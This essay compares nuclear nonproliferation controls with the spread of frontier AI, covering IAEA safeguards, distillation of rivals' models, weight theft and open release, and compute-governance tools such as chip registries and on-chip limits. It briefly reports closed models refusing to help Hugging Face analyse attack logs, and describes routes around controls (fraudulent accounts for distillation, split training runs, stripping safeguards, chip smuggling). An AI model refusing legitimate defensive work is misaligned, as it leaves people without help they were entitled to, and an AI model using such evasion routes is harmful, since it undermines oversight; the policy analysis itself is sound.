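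Critics think the thresholds are too high. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235. The same paper gives the example of 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, which counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into almost 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for nearly three bombs by the agency's figure.

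Large plants are hard to monitor at any threshold. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Detection may also come too late, because the agency has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, while converting the metal into weapon components can take as little as a week. Inspections can still deter a government that fears being caught, even if the discovery would come too late to stop its first bomb.

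### Suppliers and protectors

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research. Exporters responded that year by agreeing on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and several formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate limits on sensitive exports. The group's guidelines are voluntary, but governments have written them into national law.

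The United States and the Soviet Union also pressed their own allies not to build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less need for a bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in Eastern Europe. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional, because protection depended on staying non-nuclear. For states outside the alliances, the main pressure was the threat of sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

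### The record since Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Robichaud, he based this on a secret study from his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. Pakistan and North Korea, which weren't among the eight, also built bombs, but the wider spread Kennedy warned of did not happen.

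South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six, and began dismantling them around 1990, before telling the world that they existed. The war in Angola was ending, the Soviet threat was fading and the white minority government was preparing to hand over power. The IAEA later checked the story by reconstructing years of production records. (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but these were Soviet ones left on their territory.)

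Iraq showed the limits of inspection. It was a treaty member under safeguards, but it ran a secret weapons program partly at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors regularly visited and where they saw only what Iraq had declared. After the program came to light following the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

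Inspectors caught North Korea's false accounting in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A 1994 deal froze the known program for several years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and no government was willing to risk a war to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around the export controls. He copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's program, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. This was a serious failure of the controls, but Libya, which also bought a bomb design, had not produced enriched uranium for a weapon when it gave up its program in 2003.

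### Did control work, or did few states want the bomb?

Robichaud argues that there are only nine nuclear states mostly because the others weighed the advantages and disadvantages of building the bomb and decided against it. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to build the bomb had done so. Today about two dozen countries keep some ability to build one but do not use it. Japan and Germany have enrichment plants and advanced industries, so a shortage of material or skill cannot explain their restraint. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, also points to the stigma that governments now face if they consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

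But whether governments want nuclear weapons depends partly on the controls. South Korea and Taiwan both worked toward them in the 1970s and stopped under pressure from the United States, on which they relied for protection. Iran and North Korea make sanctions look less effective than they are, because the threat of sanctions had already failed to stop those countries. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014) that the threat works best on states that depend on the United States, and that these states seldom start a weapons program.

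Neither controls on material and equipment nor alliances are enough alone to explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and alliances made it less useful, until few governments still thought it worth building. Those that did usually succeeded, including Pakistan, whose leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get one. The main advantage of nuclear control was that few governments wanted a bomb, whereas a great many governments and companies want frontier AI and expect to profit from it.

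### Waltz and Sagan on whether more owners mean more safety

In a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better", the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. A government planning a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, and often miscalculates. Against a nuclear opponent, it would have to be certain of destroying every warhead before any could be fired back. Waltz argued that no government can be certain of this, so even a small hidden arsenal deters attack. He thought leaders needed only a wish to survive, not special wisdom, for this to work, and he expected new nuclear states to be as cautious as existing ones.

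Scott Sagan of Stanford University answered that more nuclear states would be worse. Waltz treats a state as a single calculating person, but the people who handle the weapons belong to military organizations, which follow routines and protect their own interests. Officers may favor attacking a rival before it can arm, leave their own weapons exposed to a first strike, or cover up accidents. New nuclear states may also have weaker civilian control over the military and less money for safety devices. Sagan and Waltz published their exchange as a book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, in 1995.

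Sagan's evidence came largely from American archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

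Suppose each nuclear state independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one explosion is 36% with nine nuclear states (1 − 0.999<sup>450</sup>) and 71% with 25. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but at any given accident rate, more owners means more accidents on average. Waltz's case therefore holds only if deterrence prevents enough wars to make up for the additional accidents.

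India and Pakistan are the best test so far, and both Waltz and Sagan could cite them as evidence. A year after the two countries tested weapons in 1998, they fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir. The war stayed limited, as Waltz would expect, but Sagan thought Pakistan's generals had started it because they felt protected by their new bombs. In 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan during maintenance. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

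The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence for Waltz's argument than it looks. If the chance of such a war had been 3.6% every year, the world would still have had a 5% chance of avoiding one for these 81 years. The record therefore rules out a very high risk, but a risk that nobody would knowingly accept is still possible. I find Sagan more persuasive on accidents, and Waltz on deliberate attacks between governments. Waltz's argument also applies only if the victim can identify the weapon's owner and the owner has something to lose. A person who misuses a downloaded AI model may not meet either condition.

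### Where the regime stands in 2026

The promise to disarm is in the worst shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (Guterres, 2026, *Statement by the Secretary-General*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

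Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reported in May that President Trump wants a cap on warheads that includes China, which has been unenthusiastic because its arsenal is far smaller. On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and, according to Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026), committed their countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they announced no limits.

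Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that the five recognized nuclear states are not keeping their promise to pursue disarmament. It is unclear how much disarmament by the five affects the spread of weapons to new states. The world's arsenals shrank by more than 80% after 1986, but Pakistan and North Korea still built bombs.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted that the document say Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet,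 called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", but the treaty's obligations remain in force.

Iran is the more immediate problem. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors were due there the day it began but never got in, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

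More nuclear sites came under attack in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

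The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which set back Iran's ability to make more enriched uranium. It also ended the inspections that had tracked the enriched uranium Iran already had. If that stockpile survived, 97% of the enrichment work for a bomb is done, and a small hidden plant could finish the rest.

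## How AI capability spreads from one developer to many

Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, but AI capability can spread without any transfer of scarce material. A rival can train its own model, at a price that falls every year. It can learn the leader's methods from published papers or from people it hires, or train on the answers that the leader's model gives to customers. It can also steal the leader's model weights, or download them if the leader publishes them. These routes differ greatly in cost and speed, and blocking one may only lead rivals to use another.

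### Training the same model later for less

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive route. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the computing bill for OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and the reported bill for GPT-4 three years later at up to $100 million. But matching an existing model gets cheaper with time, because chips do more work per dollar and better algorithms need less work to reach the same result. If a model costs *C*<sub>0</sub> to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, matching it after *t* years costs

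*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>.

At *r* = 3, a $100 million training run costs about $1.2 million after four years, since 3<sup>4</sup> is 81.

The older evidence fits an *r* near 3. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which gives an *r* of about 3.8. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, which gives an *r* of 3.2.

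The newest figure comes from Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing. According to the launch post on its Kimi site, Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That gain came from better algorithms and training data. AI chips have also doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, or by a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, these gains would bring *r* to roughly 3.5, and the $100 million run would cost about $640,000 after four years.

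That estimate is shaky because it rests on one company's measurement of its own models and on a chip trend that Pilz and colleagues took from older data. Small errors in *r* compound. After four years, the run would cost $6.3 million if *r* is 2 but only $160,000 if *r* is 5. The formula also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a group that can afford the final training run may still be unable to produce the model.

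Governments can slow this route by limiting who gets large numbers of advanced chips or by monitoring the biggest data centers. They have no comparable way to control a better algorithm once people know it.

### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Pilz and colleagues split the effect of falling costs in two. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more organizations can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of money buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders also get further. In their notation, hardware converts an investment *i* into an amount of computation *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and algorithms convert that computation into performance:

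*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. Suppose a model can carry out serious cyberattacks once *p* passes some threshold. The largest developer reaches that threshold first. As efficiency improves further, a company with a moderate budget reaches it, and eventually an individual can too. By then the largest developer has a much stronger model, especially if it has kept raising its spending, as OpenAI did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

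The delay gives society a period of warning. The cost formula can be turned around to estimate its length. A follower with a budget *B* can match the leader's model after

*t* = ln(*C*<sub>0</sub> / *B*) / ln *r* years.

| Follower's training budget | Wait if *r* = 2 | Wait if *r* = 3 | Wait if *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| $10 million | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
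| $1 million | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

These figures, for a model that cost $100 million, suggest years of warning before a small group can train such a model, but only months before a well-funded rival can. In that time, software companies could use the leader's model to find and repair flaws, and governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders so that knowing how to make a pathogen is less useful.

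The warning is of little use if nobody notices the capability. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may learn what a model can do only after it is widely available. A dangerous capability may also first appear in a specialized model that takes little compute to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar tools could help design biological weapons.

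Having time to prepare doesn't guarantee a defense either. A very capable protein model may still fail to find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one. If extra performance stops being useful in a field, followers catch up and the leader no longer has a better model for defense, though it may still be able to run more copies. If a model is dangerous because nobody can control it, the leader's own copy is already a threat.

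Costs keep falling for everyone else while a developer pauses to make its model safer, so a long pause by the leaders alone would use up the warning period. That period would end immediately if a developer published its model's weights or lost control of them.

### Papers and people

In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2. Its 2023 paper on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues think as frontier developers publish less, their advances reach rivals mostly when employees change jobs, information leaks, or someone else has the same idea.

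Hiring a researcher costs much less than a training run and is hard to prevent. California, where many of the American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, though the law does forbid them to take documents. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

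Secrecy also fails when other people can develop the same idea independently. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but academics in the United States reinvented and published it within a few years. In AI, some of the strongest developers still publish by choice. According to *Kimi K3开放日*, a copy of Moonshot's announcement on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the company released a technical report on K3 and software it had used in training. One of the released tools runs part of the model 1.7 to 2.2 times faster than a standard version on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. Developers with few chips can download the tool for free.

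### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer that distills a competitor's model can acquire capabilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

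That February post accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. It attributed over 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. At an assumed ten cents per exchange, they would have cost about $340,000, a small sum for a company training a frontier model. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

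Other companies and the US government describe the same pattern. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024, and Google later documented similar attempts on its Gemini models. In a joint advisory on the campaigns, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

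Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is more useful for catching up than for leading. It needs a capable model to copy and seldom produces a better one. The American companies that accuse other developers of distilling their models also lose sales to those developers, which gives them a motive to make the accusation. But the volume of traffic is hard to explain unless the answers were useful.

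A developer can block suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer may ask, and hide the step-by-step reasoning that is most useful to copy. These measures are imperfect because every answer the developer sells could also be used to train another model. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but the accounts got around that restriction. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, argued in April that better detection would eventually leave companies that rely on distillation with a weak foundation. Anthropic worries more that a distilled model keeps the dangerous skills but loses the protections against misuse.

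### Stolen weights and published weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can skip training. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal the weights. The cost of a theft depends mainly on the developer's security, and an employee with access could steal them for almost no money.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese technology site TechNews. A thief could copy a file of that size in about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about two weeks, leaving more time to detect the theft. Developers can also encrypt the weights and limit access to very few people. Sharing weights even with a trusted group is risky. Meta gave its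 first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model without stealing it. The recipients pay nothing for training, and no one can take the copies back. Removing the model's built-in protections costs little, and users sometimes weaken them by accident, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). License terms are also a weak safeguard. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

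Efforts to stop a capability from spreading only work before a model is released. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model only after showing that its risks are manageable. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. Either rule would have to bind every developer near the frontier, because a single release by any of them is enough to spread the capability.

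Users still need chips to run a model they download. K3's weights alone would fill the memory of twelve Nvidia H200 chips. That is too much for a home computer, but a cloud company can easily rent out that many chips by the hour.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which the company said made it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). It has 896 specialized parts called experts but uses only 16 at a time, so it is much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

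Moonshot ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models it tested. In one test, each model had up to 24 hours to speed up low-level code for AI chips. K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and did much better than GPT 5.6 Sol, though Fable 5's score may have been lower because it hands some requests to a weaker model. Moonshot also reported that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing this kind of code.

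Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to give the model's weights away. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this could make commercial sense because other companies could run K3 on their own chips, spreading it much further than Moonshot's data centers allowed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

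Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied sarcastically that the company must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling and training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's government also rejected the claim and insisted that the country's AI progress was its own, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

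Xia's joke is a weaker defense than it sounds. Fable 5 launched on June 9, and the US government then had it withdrawn for a time, so July 1 is probably the date it returned. Even the full five weeks would be too short to train K3 from scratch, but a developer can spend months training a model and add distillation in the last weeks. Xia's dates are also irrelevant to the 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic reported in February.

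Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quoted researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation against Moonshot, and some of them stressed K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published later, in September, mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That makes it more plausible that someone copied Fable, but it doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from copying. Moonshot probably did distill Claude, and its engineering advances are probably real too. If K3 would have been nearly as good without Claude's answers, even perfect protection against distillation would not have delayed it much.

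Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, and anyone could then download, adapt and run the model (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The technical report added results on nearly twenty of Moonshot's internal test sets, but the index that Mozilla used in September is more useful for an outside comparison. Closed models held its top places, which fits Moonshot's description of K3 as strong but not the best. Because the weights are public, outsiders can also run their own tests without Moonshot's permission.

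### How far behind, and how many

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Mozilla put the average lag for September 2026 at about four months. K3's weights were released seven weeks after Fable 5 first launched, but K3 was still weaker than Fable 5, so the actual lag was longer than seven weeks.

Falling costs alone don't explain how a follower could catch up in four months. At *r* = 3, the cost of matching a model drops by only about 31% in that time, so a follower relying on that drop alone would have to spend more than two-thirds of what the leader spent. Moonshot described its computing resources as limited. If it spent much less than Anthropic, it must have made up the difference with better algorithms, published research or distillation.

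The average lag is also a poor guide to danger. It understates the gap if open models do better on familiar tests than on new work, or if the leading developers have stronger unreleased models. But for an attacker the gap may be smaller than the average suggests, because a closed model may refuse to help with hacking or biology, and a somewhat weaker open model without working protections could be more useful. Closed models also refused to help a defender in July, when Hugging Face tried to use them to analyze its attack logs.

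There is no agreed count of frontier developers, because it depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Adding Meta, xAI and the six Chinese companies in the American advisory gives eleven, though the agencies listed those six for distillation and some are probably well behind. Eleven is close to the number of states with nuclear weapons. Many more people and organizations hold the weights of a near-frontier model, and nobody can count them.

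### Copying a file or building an enrichment plant

Training a frontier model is expensive, but downloading a copy of K3 takes only an afternoon. By contrast, a state that has enriched enough uranium for one bomb must repeat the work for a second.

The closest nuclear parallel to a leaked research method is A. Q. Khan's sale of centrifuge technology. Khan's customers still had to enrich uranium themselves, whereas someone who downloads weights gets the finished product. Distillation has no good nuclear parallel, because it would be as if a country could enrich uranium by buying electricity from another country's reactor.

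The nuclear comparison holds best for developers who train models from scratch, because they need large data centers full of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Running a model for millions of users also takes many chips, as Moonshot discovered within three days. But an attacker may need only one copy of a model, which would run on a dozen or so chips, too few to stand out among the millions in ordinary use.

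## Which nuclear controls could work for AI

Most proposals for nuclear-style control of AI focus on the compute used to train frontier models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons to control compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models: large clusters of chips are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and engineers can count the calculations the chips perform.

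Each of the main nuclear tools has a rough AI counterpart.

| Nuclear control | AI counterpart | What it could reveal or stop | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for uranium and plutonium | A registry of advanced chips | Missing chips | Chips emit no radiation, and inspectors would first have to find the existing ones |
| Inspections, seals and cameras | Data-center visits, power readings and records of chip use | A large secret training run | Developers can split or disguise the work |
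| Limits on enrichment | A cap on the computation used in training | Models trained above the cap | Better algorithms achieve more below it |
| Supplier controls | Limits on exports of chips and chipmaking machines | Large purchases by barred buyers | Smuggling, chips rented abroad, new chipmakers |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA | A treaty on chips or training, with an agency to check it | Secret national projects | The United States and China may not agree |
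| Threats to attack nuclear plants | Threats to sabotage data centers | A rival's attempt to dominate through AI | Misjudgment, and copies of the weights elsewhere |

### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced AI chips come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists that has both civilian and military uses. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips make up about 1 in 400,000 chips, so governments could control them without restricting phones or laptops.

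A chip registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a number, and sellers would record every transfer. If a chip disappeared, its last registered holder would have to account for it. Auditors could check a random sample of each company's chips. If a company had diverted 5% of its chips, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). If it had diverted only 1%, the chance would be 63%.

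Chips are harder to control than uranium in one way, because they can be reused. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a chip can train many models and then run them. However, chips become outdated within a few years, while enriched uranium stays usable indefinitely. Belfield argues that this makes stockpiling chips a poor way around the controls, because a developer cut off from new chips soon cannot compete at the frontier. Old chips can still run a dangerous model, though.

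The IAEA can use 25 kg of uranium-235 as a fixed threshold because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. Chips have no such threshold, because the number needed to train a dangerous model depends on algorithms, which improve every year.

### What inspectors could see in a data center

A data center's electricity use and heat reveal its size but not its purpose, since training AI can look much like simulating the climate. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but only where the operators cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against someone trying to disguise the work.

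Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centers are secretly training models, and the software misclassifies 5% of those sites and 5% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the sites that are secretly training models and about 50 that are not, so a flag could justify a visit but not an accusation.

Governments could start physical inspections now, if companies and other governments let them in. Companies would worry about trade secrets, so Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the chips or their remote monitoring. A more ambitious method would check the training itself. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector could then rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training on a computer that both sides trust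 and compare the results with the saved weights. The IAEA does something similar when it takes its own measurements at a plant and compares them with the plant's books. Nobody has yet made the training check secure and efficient enough for a frontier model.

Checking a chip's location is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but making it seem closer would require copying its secret key or building a dedicated relay. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years. The test would help catch smugglers, but it would not show what a chip is computing.

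### Limits built into the chip

Engineers have also proposed chips that would enforce limits themselves. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a circuit that the chip needs. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the block disables its circuit until the owner enters a new license from the regulator. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up only 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

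A developer could get around limits on single chips by dividing a large training run among many chips that each stay within their allowance. A second design therefore puts each chip in a sealed case with another processor that monitors everything going in and out. The added processor attaches a receipt to each result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished model. If someone opens the case, that processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip.

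In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine such mechanisms into a global "pause button" for training runs above a set size. They thought a simple licensing system could be ready within a year as a software update to existing chips, but it would be easy to tamper with. The sealed processor would need several years of research.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most useful for an international treaty were generally the least ready. Limits built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would be in wide use by some point between late 2031 and 2034. By Ansari's pessimistic estimate, new chip factories and new training methods will have weakened this kind of control by about 2032. The ratings are one researcher's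 reading of other people's work, but they suggest that a treaty relying on these chips probably couldn't work before the 2030s.

The chips would not need to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could open and alter them one at a time, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could find the damage. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be worse, because every chip from that production run would have it.

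Importing countries might object to the licenses even if the technology worked, because their hospitals and banks could lose AI services whenever a foreign government refused a renewal. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot switch off a member's reactors. Some designers would have a group of governments approve licenses by majority vote, but no one has worked out such a system in detail.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

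The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Regulators like this kind of threshold because they can apply it before training begins, when nobody can test the model. But it measures only the computation used in training, and better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

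Both the number of operations and the cost of matching a given model therefore fall each year. Cheaper chips don't explain the fall in operations, because they only lower the price of each one. At the yearly gain of about 2.5 times that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, matching a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take 6.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in three years, far below the European threshold.

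Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the compute threshold whenever a developer reaches a given level of performance with less compute. This keeps control of a particular capability, but each reduction brings in more universities and small companies. Some researchers instead want the EU to raise its threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, because developers keep using more compute and a fixed number covers more and more models. Raising it keeps the list of regulated developers short, but a single threshold cannot do this and also keep control of a particular capability.

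Developers can also get around a threshold wherever it is set. They can train a large model in secret, never release it, and distill it into a smaller one below the limit. They can use less computation in training and more when the model answers questions. They can also split the training into smaller jobs. In one analysis that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each.

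Splitting a frontier training run across sites would be much harder, though it is easier than it used to be. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet lines. K3 has 280 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so frontier developers still need large data centers.

### Chip exports and smuggling in late 2026

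Export controls are the most developed nuclear-style tool in use for AI. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and persuaded allies to limit sales of chipmaking machines. In 2024 Belfield judged the controls mostly successful and smuggling relatively insignificant.

That second judgment now looks too optimistic. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly $31,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips. If they were all in one data center and each ran at half its top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, they could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about six weeks. They would need well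 over a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, which Belfield gave as the frontier in 2024.

NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that on December 3, 2026, Huang acknowledged for the first time that people had smuggled Nvidia's advanced chips to China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the Senate Banking Committee (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). As Nvidia's chief executive, Huang had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and he insisted that the company had followed the rules.

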